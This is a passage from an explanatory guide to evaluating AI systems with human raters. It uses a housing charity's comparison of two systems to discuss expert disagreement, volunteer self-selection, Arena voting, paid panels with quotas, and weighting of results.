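Using a developer's own staff as raters raises several of these problems at once. They have a stake in the result, may recognise their system's style and probably share the company's idea of a good answer. Kocaman and colleagues faced this difficulty because their company, John Snow Labs, had trained two of the three models in the comparison, the third being OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company's smaller model did well. On the factual accuracy of clinical summaries, for instance, the doctors preferred it in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%.

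The paper is inconsistent about who the doctors were. One passage describes them as externally hired, another as "employees of our organization", and a third says that they were contractors who had worked with the company before. Kocaman and colleagues list these safeguards:

- The doctors had no part in developing or testing the models and had not seen their outputs before.
- They did not know which model had written an answer, and the order of the answers varied.
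- They received training on bias and on scoring by the rubric.
- The company measured their agreement, and had them rate the same items again after two weeks.

Hiding the source makes it hard to favour an employer deliberately and is probably the most useful of these measures. Agreement statistics and repeat ratings help much less because neither can reveal a preference that all three doctors share. None of the safeguards addresses the company's control over the design. The company chose conciseness as one of three equally weighted criteria, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that training for brevity may explain their models' success on it. They recommend that future studies consider a fully independent team. If a supplier offers the charity its own experts, the charity could accept their help in writing test questions but should find the raters and choose the criteria itself.

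### How far carefully chosen experts agree

Well-chosen experts can still disagree. In GDPval, experts saw a task with its background files and ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models, though they may have recognised some models by their style. The main comparison covered 220 tasks. Each model produced three pieces of work per task, and three experts compared each piece with a professional's, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

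With all this care, agreement between experts was 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The agreement formula counts one expert's tie and another's pick of a winner as half an agreement, and it doesn't correct for chance. If experts prefer the model half the time, chance agreement is about 50%, and 71% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, which puts chance agreement, ignoring ties, at about 78%. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged agreement over strong and weak models, so the 71% can't be converted into a single kappa.

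A further check shows how uncertain one expert's verdict is. Other experts were asked how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

Each verdict covered everything at once, including accuracy, layout and style. Two accountants might disagree because one missed a wrong total, or because both saw it but one cared more about the clear presentation. The percentage is the same in either case, so someone has to ask the experts why they disagreed.

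### Three psychiatrists with the same rubric

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists each rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four models had each replied to 90 messages. The psychiatrists rated every reply on eight criteria, using a five-point scale with a written description for each score, and did not know which model had written it. In a 90-minute calibration session beforehand, they went through the rubric, rated practice examples and discussed their differences.

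Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor on every criterion. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, which is how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system and recommends professional help. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556.

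Disagreement was also greater on some of the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the subjects with the most disagreement, although the average difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, but a charity or a hospital would want the most agreement on these subjects.

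The average scores show that the psychiatrists did not simply differ in how strict they were.

| Criterion | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

After the rating, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. For every reply, Psychiatrist A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed a reply that avoided harm, even if it did little else. B cared most about whether people would go on to seek help, and worried about a reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C stressed that users differ widely in culture and circumstances. Since an AI system can't know those circumstances, C wanted it to remind users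 that it was an AI and not a professional.

This difference strongly affected the scores for boundaries. C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. A thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that an average of their scores does not represent any psychiatrist's judgement.

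The interviews make this believable, but they don't rule out simpler explanations. Under the rubric, a score of 4 for boundaries requires a "clear role statement", while a reply with no disclaimer fits a score of 2. C may have followed this wording more closely than A did. If so, splitting the criterion would remove part of the gap. One item could cover whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and another whether it recommends professional help when needed. The psychiatrists could then agree on what each reply contained and still disagree about how much the AI disclaimer matters.

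It is also unclear whether C used the harm scale as written. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores suggest that C saw the least danger of the psychiatrists. But Jafari and colleagues take them to mean that C saw the most danger, and count this as evidence of a consistent outlook. If C used the scale backwards, some of the disagreement was simply a mistake. Otherwise, C found the replies safe but cold and not open enough about coming from an AI.

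The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from that of personal habit. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have come up with principled reasons for choices they had made quickly.

### Disagreement across 60,896 judgements

A much larger dataset points to other causes. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations for testing AI models, and each judgement in it records whether one physician thought that one answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, in which 186 physicians applied 34 criteria to 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion. They divided the variation in the "met" and "not met" labels into three parts:

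- 2.4% lay with the physician, because some physicians are more lenient than others across the board.
- 15.8% lay with the criterion, because answers meet some criteria more often than others.
- 81.8% was the remainder.

The 81.8% remainder includes real differences in quality, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. Two physicians may agree completely on those differences, so the figure does not measure disagreement alone. It also includes physicians' particular reactions to particular answers, and careless errors.

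The disagreement rate is a better guide. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and chose "met" in 77% of judgements. Two physicians who each chose "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on about 65% of cases, so the observed 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. This is approximate because about 6% of cases had more than two physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that could predict disagreement. They found no effect from having physicians judge cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, so they could have missed a real benefit from matching experts to subjects.

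Missing information had the clearest effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already made a separate group decision about what kind of uncertainty the conversation involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | comparison group |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

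Unlike the ratios in the literary study, these are ordinary odds ratios: 0.28 / 0.72 divided by 0.132 / 0.868 gives about 2.55.

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because physicians can agree that medicine has no firm answer and that a reply ought to say so. But when someone asks about a headache without giving their age or other symptoms, each physician has to imagine the patient, and they may imagine different people. Psychiatrist B made the same point in an interview with Jafari and colleagues.

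The effect is large for the affected cases but explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the disagreement in HealthBench still has no known cause. Borgohain and Mariathas did not collect new ratings with the missing facts added, so they have not shown that adding them would reduce disagreement among physicians.

### Why the two studies differ

Jafari and colleagues attribute disagreement to differences between experts, while in HealthBench the physician's identity seems hardly to matter. The findings differ partly because their figures measure different things. The 2.4% in HealthBench reflects only how lenient each physician is overall. A physician who is strict about one criterion and generous about another, as psychiatrist C was, may have an ordinary average and add almost nothing to that figure.

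Borgohain and Mariathas tested for such differences by allowing each physician's strictness to vary by criterion. These differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variation first assigned to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. Personal standards therefore matter more in HealthBench than the 2.4% suggests, though far less than they did for boundaries in the psychiatric study.

In a panel of three, one expert with an unusual standard can dominate the result, and nobody can tell whether that standard is rare in the profession. In a panel of 186 physicians, like HealthBench's, one such expert has little effect on the total. But a bigger panel doesn't make any two experts agree more. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two physicians each, so most disagreements were one against one, with no majority to suggest which view was more common.

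The scales differed as well. Raters can use a five-point scale differently, so A might give a reply 4 and C might give it 2 even if they think it equally good. With only "met" and "not met", two physicians who would have scored an answer 3 and 5 may give the same verdict. The simpler scale therefore hides some real disagreement as well as differences in habit, because it can't show that one physician thought the answer barely good enough.

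Criteria probably matter more than either. Raters need more judgment to score a broad quality such as empathy than to check for something visible in the text. Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they had the same three experts apply 21 criteria. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.69 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. It fell to 0.43 for showing understanding through paraphrase and 0.29 for communicating an understanding of the person's experiences. The experts' shared background may have raised all these figures, but it can't easily explain why they agreed much more on some criteria than on others.

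Finally, the studies covered different subjects. Psychiatrists rarely have a physical test to settle a disagreement about a patient, whereas many HealthBench questions came from fields such as family and emergency medicine. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes.

Neither study had experts rate the same item twice, so neither shows how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. Kocaman and colleagues' study gives some indication, because its doctors repeated their ratings after two weeks. About 83% of the labels stayed the same, and each doctor's ICC with their own earlier ratings was between 0.60 and 0.93. Between doctors, the single-rater ICC for factual accuracy was only 0.076 in one of the main comparisons. Each doctor seems to have had a fairly stable standard that the others did not share, even for factual accuracy.

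### Finding the cause of a disagreement

To find out why its advisers disagree, the charity can combine methods that these studies used separately. Before the rating, it should ask each adviser to write a few lines on what makes housing advice good or dangerous. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook in advance, and doing so means that advisers can't write the statement to justify scores they have already given. Advisers should also give a one-sentence reason whenever they reject an answer.

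After the rating, the charity calculates agreement and each adviser's average score for every criterion. If one adviser's scores run opposite to everyone else's, the charity asks whether they may have read the scale backwards. It then goes through the answers the advisers disagreed on.

1. **Repeat the rating.** About two weeks later, each adviser rates the disputed answers again, mixed with some undisputed ones and without seeing anyone's earlier verdict. If an adviser's verdict changes, the first disagreement may have been a slip.
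2. **Ask for reasons separately.** Each adviser explains the verdict alone and says what fact would change it. A group discussion at this stage could lead junior advisers to adopt a senior colleague's view.
3. **Check the facts.** If the advisers rely on different rules, someone looks up the law.
4. **Supply what was missing.** If they imagined different tenants, the charity gives them all the same details, such as the type of tenancy, and asks for a new verdict.
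5. **Compare their readings of the criterion.** Advisers may agree on everything the answer says but disagree about what counts as "serious".
6. **Look for a pattern.** If they still disagree, the charity checks whether each adviser gives the same reason for other answers, and whether it fits the statement from before the rating.

The results will not always be clear. An adviser can hold a principle but apply it carelessly, and two people may be consistent because both repeat the same mistake. Still, the process separates causes of disagreement that need different responses.

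| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The adviser's verdict changes on a second reading, or the law contradicts it | Correct the rating, keep the original and report how many changed |
| Missing facts | Advisers imagined different tenants and agree once they have the same details | Add the details, or rate how well the answer deals with the gap |
| Unclear criterion | Advisers agree about the answer but read the criterion differently | Reword or split the criterion, then rate all the answers again |
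| Difference of principle | Advisers agree on the facts and the wording, and give the same reasons repeatedly | Report the verdicts separately and choose a standard openly |

Errors are the simplest to deal with, but the charity should look for them among the undisputed answers too, because checking only the disputed ratings would miss mistakes that two advisers both made. It should also decide in advance what justifies dropping an adviser. Missing most of the planted errors could be a reason, but disagreeing with the majority is not enough.

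If advisers disagree because a question leaves out a fact, such as the type of tenancy, adding it may help them agree. But real tenants will go on leaving it out, so the results would apply to questions that the charity rarely receives. When tenants do send questions in this form, it would be better to keep the wording and assess whether the answer asks for the missing detail or explains how the advice depends on it.

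Experts sometimes disagree because the text contains nothing to judge. Kiuchi and colleagues asked experts to rate how well a counsellor responded when a client argued against changing. The simulated clients were so compliant that they rarely did, and the ICC for a single expert was 0.03, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for the other criteria. If the charity had this problem, it would need different test questions or a "does not apply" option, because more training for the experts would not solve it.

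Jafari and colleagues argue against longer calibration sessions when experts differ on principle. They think that experts who discuss a question until they agree may only be conforming, and that discussion cannot reveal a correct answer if none exists. This is a good argument once the charity has ruled out the other causes of disagreement, but it is a weaker reason not to look for those causes, as the wording of the boundaries criterion shows.

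The charity should then find out whether the difference affects its decision. Suppose two advisers both find serious errors in five of system B's 100 answers and disagree about 12 more. Five of the 12 disagreements turn out to be slips by an adviser, and under the law two of those five answers contain a serious error. Four more depend on missing facts, and the advisers then agree that two of those answers are seriously wrong. System B now has nine answers with serious errors and three still in dispute. The same process for system A leaves four with serious errors and two in dispute.

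All five disputed answers tell tenants to report their landlord to the council but don't warn them that the landlord might retaliate. One adviser considers the omission a serious error. The other thinks a warning would frighten people out of reporting dangerous homes.

| | Errors if the warning is optional | Errors if the warning is essential |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 6% |
| System B | 9% | 12% |

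The charity had planned to reject any system with serious errors in more than 5% of its answers. B fails under either adviser's standard, but A passes only if the warning is optional. Averaging the two advisers' figures would put A at exactly 5%, so A would pass without anyone learning that the decision depended on their disagreement about the warning. The charity should publish both figures and ask someone who doesn't know which system would benefit to decide whether the warning is essential.

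## Recruiting volunteers and correcting for who comes forward

To test its second claim, the charity needs a panel of tenants without legal training. Almost any tenant would qualify, so the charity has no credentials to check. But only some tenants will agree to take part, and this self-selected group may judge the answers differently from those who decline.

The charity could ask colleagues and students who rent, appeal for unpaid volunteers in its newsletter, invite every visitor to its website to vote, pay members of an online research panel, or draw a random sample from the tenants who have sent it questions. Even a random sample is partly self-selected, because nobody has to reply.

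### Where people select themselves

Self-selection can happen when people hear about a study, when they agree to join, when they decide whether to finish, and when they choose which texts to judge.

| Source of raters | Who hears of the study | Who agrees | Who finishes | Who chooses the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and students | People close to the evaluators | Those who feel obliged or want to help | Probably most of them | Usually the evaluators |
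| Unpaid volunteers | Newsletter readers and their friends | People with free time and an interest in housing | Those who stay interested | Usually the evaluators |
| Visitors to an open website | People who already use the site | Visitors who bother to vote | One vote is enough, but a few people may vote very often | The visitors, if they type their own questions |
| Paid panel | People who have joined the panel | Those who think the fee is worth it | Most people, if payment depends on it | Usually the evaluators |
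| Random sample | Everyone whose name comes up | Those who answer the invitation | Those who stay interested | Usually the evaluators |

Colleagues and students are the easiest raters to find. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human ratings, all from twelve graduate students who scored 150 items on three scales. Their average scores were highly reliable. The statistical model behind that result treats the raters as a random sample from a broader population of human annotators, but in practice the high reliability suggests that another twelve graduate students would give similar averages. That may be enough for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it is weak evidence about how other people would answer the study's moral questions.

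Some people agree to take part and then don't turn up. In *People studying people*, a book on the errors that human participants bring into research, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) found 20 studies that reported the proportion of no-shows. The median was 31.5%. At that rate, the charity would need to book about 88 tenants to get 60 at its rating sessions (60 / 0.685).

Booking more people keeps the sample large enough but doesn't replace the kind of person who stays away. People who drop out halfway can distort the results more than those who never come. Suppose each tenant reads answers from only one system, and a quarter of those reading system A's answers give up in confusion. The remaining tenants are those who coped best, so A's clarity score will be too high. The charity should count the dropouts for each system and report them with the ratings.

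It should also assign the questions at random. If tenants choose for themselves, people facing eviction will probably pick the eviction questions, and a different group will rate the answers about deposits.

### How volunteers differ from other people

Psychologists have found ways to study people who decline to take part in research. One is to take a group that has already taken a test, such as new college students, ask for volunteers, and compare the earlier scores of those who accept and those who decline. Another is to send repeated requests and see whether people who reply late differ from those who reply at once.

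From hundreds of such results, Rosnow and Rosenthal identified 17 characteristics of volunteers. They were most confident that volunteers are better educated, of higher social class, more intelligent, more sociable and keener on approval. The evidence on education was the most consistent, with 24 of 26 studies finding volunteers significantly better educated. Women were more likely to volunteer in general, though not for stressful experiments. The evidence that volunteers are younger was weaker. Rosnow and Rosenthal counted significant results, a method they call crude, so their list shows the direction of each difference but not its size.

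Several of these differences could affect the charity's results. Better-educated tenants may follow a complicated answer that would confuse others. Tenants who want approval may praise whichever system they think the charity favours. In one experiment on persuasion, volunteers who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand responded too readily to the persuasive message, while non-volunteers moved in the opposite direction. The invitation therefore shouldn't mention that the charity hopes to switch to system B.

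Interest in the topic also makes people more likely to volunteer. An appeal headed "Help us improve our advice on evictions" will attract tenants who have faced eviction and know more about it than most. Asking again may not help much, because volunteering is partly a habit. In studies that asked people to volunteer twice, the median correlation between volunteering the first time and the second was 0.80 when the task was the same and 0.42 when it was different.

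Volunteers can look like better raters. When Rosnow and Rosenthal repeated some items in a questionnaire, the median correlation between people's two answers was 0.68 for volunteers and 0.48 for non-volunteers. An evaluator who judged raters only by consistency would prefer the volunteers, even if their opinions were unusual.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many people stay out and how different they are:

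error = P × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

Here P is the proportion of the population that did not reply. Rosnow and Rosenthal illustrate the formula with a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers. The growers' true average, 329 trees each, was already on record.

| | Replied so far | Average trees, replied | Average trees, not replied | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
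| After the first mailing | 10% | 456 | 315 | 127 |
| After the second | 27% | 408 | 300 | 79 |
| After the third | 41% | 385 | 290 | 56 |

Growers with more trees replied sooner. Two reminders cut the error by more than half, but the 41% of growers who had replied by then still gave an average that was 17% too high. In most evaluations, nobody knows the average for those who did not reply, so the evaluator can calculate P but not the error.

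### Whether payment removes the difference

Payment attracts people who would not take part out of interest alone. Rosnow and Rosenthal found that larger incentives bring in more volunteers, especially when they are given in advance as gifts, whether or not the person agrees to take part. But members of a paid panel have still chosen to join it, and they differ from the public in many of the same ways as unpaid volunteers do.

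*Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* (Strange, Enos and colleagues, 2019) compared unpaid volunteers at an online laboratory run by Harvard University with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online tasks. The last column below comes from a 2012 face-to-face survey of the American public.

| | Unpaid volunteers | Paid workers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
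| Women | 57.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Average age | 43.3 | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Average years of education | 15.1 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Own their home | 51.8% | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| No religion | 43.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |

The two online groups were much closer to each other than to the public in education, home ownership and religion. Payment changed the balance of men and women, and the paid workers were further from the public in age. Some of the gap in religion may reflect changes in the country since 2012.

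The groups differed much more in their motives. Among the volunteers, 85.7% said they would probably take part in online studies with no chance of payment, compared with 15.2% of the paid workers. This difference is the main argument for volunteers, because people who take part out of interest gain nothing by rushing and have little reason to lie about themselves to qualify, which some paid workers do. Volunteers also have less to gain from using a chatbot to do the work.

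Strange and colleagues used 11 tests across two surveys to check whether this showed in the quality of the responses. Volunteers did better on five. For example, they spent longer reading the instructions and were less likely to give the same answer to a whole block of questions. Paid workers did better on two, one of which was a hidden attention check that regular survey-takers may have learned to spot. The other four showed no significant difference.

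The comparison may make the volunteers look better than they are, because the paid workers received $1 for a survey of about 15 minutes, or roughly $4 an hour. The study therefore shows that volunteers can match badly paid workers. Strange and colleagues also work at Harvard, and none of their tests involved judging generated text.

The volunteers reproduced the results of six well-known social science experiments, which is encouraging, but those experiments compared groups that had received different wording or information. If the volunteers are more liberal than the public, both groups are too, and the difference between them may stay the same. When the charity asks what share of tenants prefer system A, any such leaning biases the estimate.

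Experiments and correlations can also go wrong if the relationship being studied differs between volunteers and other people. Buchanan (2018), in *Personality biases in different types of 'internet samples' can influence research outcomes*, compared 245 Americans who had sought out an online personality test with 298 members of a paid panel, all aged between 18 and 25. The volunteers scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and an interest in culture. Among the volunteers, people who preferred to vote Democrat were more open than those who preferred to vote Republican, but Buchanan found no significant difference among the paid panel.

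A significant result in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the relationships differ, and the two groups together included only 105 Republican voters. There is stronger evidence for the difference in openness. The groups were similar in age and in the same country, so balancing them by age and nationality would not have removed that difference. People who enjoy trying out new chatbots may differ from other users in a similar way.

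### Open voting on Arena

The best-known evaluation by volunteers is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a question and sees answers from two unnamed AI models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The site combines the votes into a public ranking, using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A gap of 400 points between two models' scores means the stronger model's odds of winning are ten to one.

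Voters can't favour a model by name, and they know what they wanted from their own question. The site is also cheap to use and had collected more than two million votes by October 2024. But people select themselves at every stage, by finding the site, choosing what to ask, deciding whether to vote and deciding how often to return. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the system, most users are probably researchers and hobbyists interested in language models, and their questions may not reflect other uses.

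A small proportion of voters also has a large influence. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. The paper identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office, and one person may appear under several addresses.

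Chen and colleagues also found that the voters' standards had changed. They included only models whose published versions had stayed the same, so that any change would have to come from the voters, their questions or the site. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often both early and late in the period, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after they adjusted for the type and difficulty of the questions and for changes to the site.

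Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Their choice between the two models was much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. If the charity had volunteers accept or reject A's answers in spring and B's in autumn, B could lose just because people had come to expect more. The charity should collect ratings of both systems over the same weeks.

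### Careless and dishonest votes

The people who run an open site can't easily tell whether a voter has read the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless votes could affect the ranking. They took 55,000 real Arena votes on 64 models, assumed these were sincere, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the positions of three models.

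| Model | Original place | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. Random votes don't favour any model. On average they pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so a model that would have won 60% of its contests wins 59% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50). The models probably changed places because they were so closely matched that a little noise could reorder them. Llama-2-13b, for instance, fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%. The full ranking uses many more votes, which should make it steadier. Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless, so the 10% is an assumption.

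Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately directed 10% of the votes to a chosen model, the three models they tried this with rose four, nine and seven places. In October 2024 they also cast 100 automated votes, showing that a program could get past the site's checks. They made every one of these votes a tie to avoid distorting the ranking.

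Bad votes are hard to remove afterwards. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, and the students hardly agreed even with clear criteria and unlimited time. A site that deleted votes for disagreeing with the majority would therefore delete many sincere ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their votes, which may discourage careless voting, and checking each person's overall ranking of the models instead of individual votes.

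### The dispute over Arena's ranking

The most prominent criticism of Arena concerns the models that voters see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on the site and published only the best results. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores is usually partly due to luck, even if all the versions are equally good. The paper also found that Arena showed the large companies' models more often, which gave those companies more data on what voters like. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

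Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. It estimated that private testing gives a model an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. On the site's scale, 11 extra points would let a model win about 51.6% of its contests against an equally good one. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

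They also disagreed about how much of the voting data involves open models, which their makers let others download. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%. In the paper, Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with only their weights published at 29.7%, a total of 38.6%, so the disagreement here is mostly about which models to call open.

Arena's answer about new votes is reasonable for lucky scores, because luck averages out. But new votes don't correct for self-selection, since the new voters come to the site in the same way as the old ones, and Arena's reply doesn't discuss who votes. These voters may be the right raters for a company that sells to AI enthusiasts. The charity's tenants are a different population, and even an honest Arena ranking would not show which system the tenants would understand better.

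### Paid panels with quotas

Another approach is to set quotas, deciding in advance how many people to recruit from each group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used quotas for HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 AI models by 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain. They recruited through Prolific, as the literary study did for its general readers. They sorted participants into 22 overlapping groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group.

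As on Arena, participants chose their own topic and compared two unnamed models. But they had to send at least three messages, and an AI monitor warned those who made little effort. They picked the better model, or declared a tie, on each of four qualities and overall. Going by the study's totals, participants made about one comparison each on average, so a small group of enthusiasts could not dominate the results as it can on Arena.

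Petrova and colleagues then weighted the results to match census data. They also measured how far each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. A panel of mostly young people would have overstated how highly older people rank the model.

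Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Chance alone is less likely to explain the much larger effect of age, since the groups were of similar size. The study did not balance its participants by education, income or gender, so we can't tell from it whether age matters more than those.

Petrova and colleagues all work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of panel their study recommends over open voting. They have published their data, so others can check the calculations, but not how people outside Prolific would have voted. A 70-year-old who does paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, yet the census weighting counts them as typical of their age group. The study gives its top-ranked model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 95.6% probability of being the best, but this figure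 accounts only for random error and not for this self-selection.

An earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), tried to reach more countries. Researchers paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas so that Prolific's many European and North American members would not crowd out other regions. Participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Even the two matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures.

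PRISM shows why the choice of topic matters as well as who takes part. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Model rankings also changed with the topic. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. If older people rate a model differently, the reason may be their taste or the questions they ask. The charity can separate the two by giving everyone questions from the same set.

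Kirk and colleagues also simulated different panels choosing one model for everybody. Compared with a representative panel of 100, a panel of 100 white Americans seemed to slightly improve the average rating across the whole American sample, but it left non-white participants worse off. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have missed this. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared, so any single choice would have disappointed many people.

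### Weighting the results

Suppose the charity skips the quotas and recruits 200 unpaid volunteers through social media. It shows them answers from both systems and asks which they prefer. Of the volunteers, 80% are under 35, and 60% of these prefer A. Only 40% of the older volunteers do. The raw result is a win for A:

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 56%

The charity's records show that only 30% of the tenants who use its website are under 35. Post-stratification keeps each group's result but counts it according to the group's share of the target population:

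0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 40% = 46%

B now wins only because the charity has corrected the balance between younger and older volunteers. Each younger volunteer counts as 0.375 of a person (0.30 / 0.80) and each older one as 3.5 (0.70 / 0.20).

Weighting makes the result less precise, because 70% of it now depends on 40 older volunteers. The 95% confidence interval around the 46% runs from about 35% to 57%, so the charity can't be sure that B is ahead. Quotas aim at the same balance but bring in more older tenants. If the charity had used them to recruit 60 younger and 140 older tenants, the same percentages would have given an interval from about 39% to 53%.

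Weighting also assumes that the older tenants who volunteered think like those who didn't. Suppose only 30% of the older non-volunteers prefer A. Volunteers are a tiny part of the population, so the true share of all tenants who prefer A is about 39% (0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 30%), but the weighted result is still 46%. Researchers could not detect this error from the volunteers' ratings, and recruiting more volunteers from the same source would not reduce it.

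The error could equally go the other way, and the charity can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. If 60% of younger tenants prefer A, A reaches 50% overall when about 46% of older tenants prefer it. Among older volunteers, 40% preferred A, so A would draw level if its support among older tenants as a whole were six points higher. A gap of that size is quite possible, so the overall estimate of 46% for A is a poor basis for choosing B.

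Weighting by more characteristics can help if the charity knows them for both the volunteers and the target population. It has records of age and type of tenancy, but probably not of confidence with computers or trust in charities.

### Reaching people who did not come forward

Buchanan recommends recruiting through several routes and comparing the results. If tenants from the newsletter, a paid panel and the charity's waiting room all prefer B by a similar margin, the preference is less likely to be due to self-selection through any one route. If the results differ, the charity should find out why before combining them. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, because all three routes could miss the same people, such as tenants who work long hours.

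The charity can limit the uncertainty better with a random sample, because it knows how many people declined. It could draw 300 names at random from the tenants who have sent questions through the website, enclose a small voucher with every invitation and send two reminders. It could also let people rate by phone or on paper, and pay everyone who takes part.

Suppose 120 tenants reply, and 42% of them prefer A. For A to reach 50% among all 300, about 55% of the 180 who did not reply would have to prefer it, 13 points more than among those who did. The charity could phone a random selection of the 180 and ask them to compare one pair of answers. Even a few dozen replies could show a large difference, though some people will refuse this call too. The charity should publish the response rate and the 55% figure beside the result, so that readers can judge whether a 13-point gap is plausible.

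## Briefing and training the raters

Once the charity has recruited its advisers and tenants, it has to brief them. The brief is everything that raters read before they start: the instructions, any worked examples and the rubric (a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each). If two advisers understand "serious error" differently, the charity may mistake this for a disagreement about the texts.

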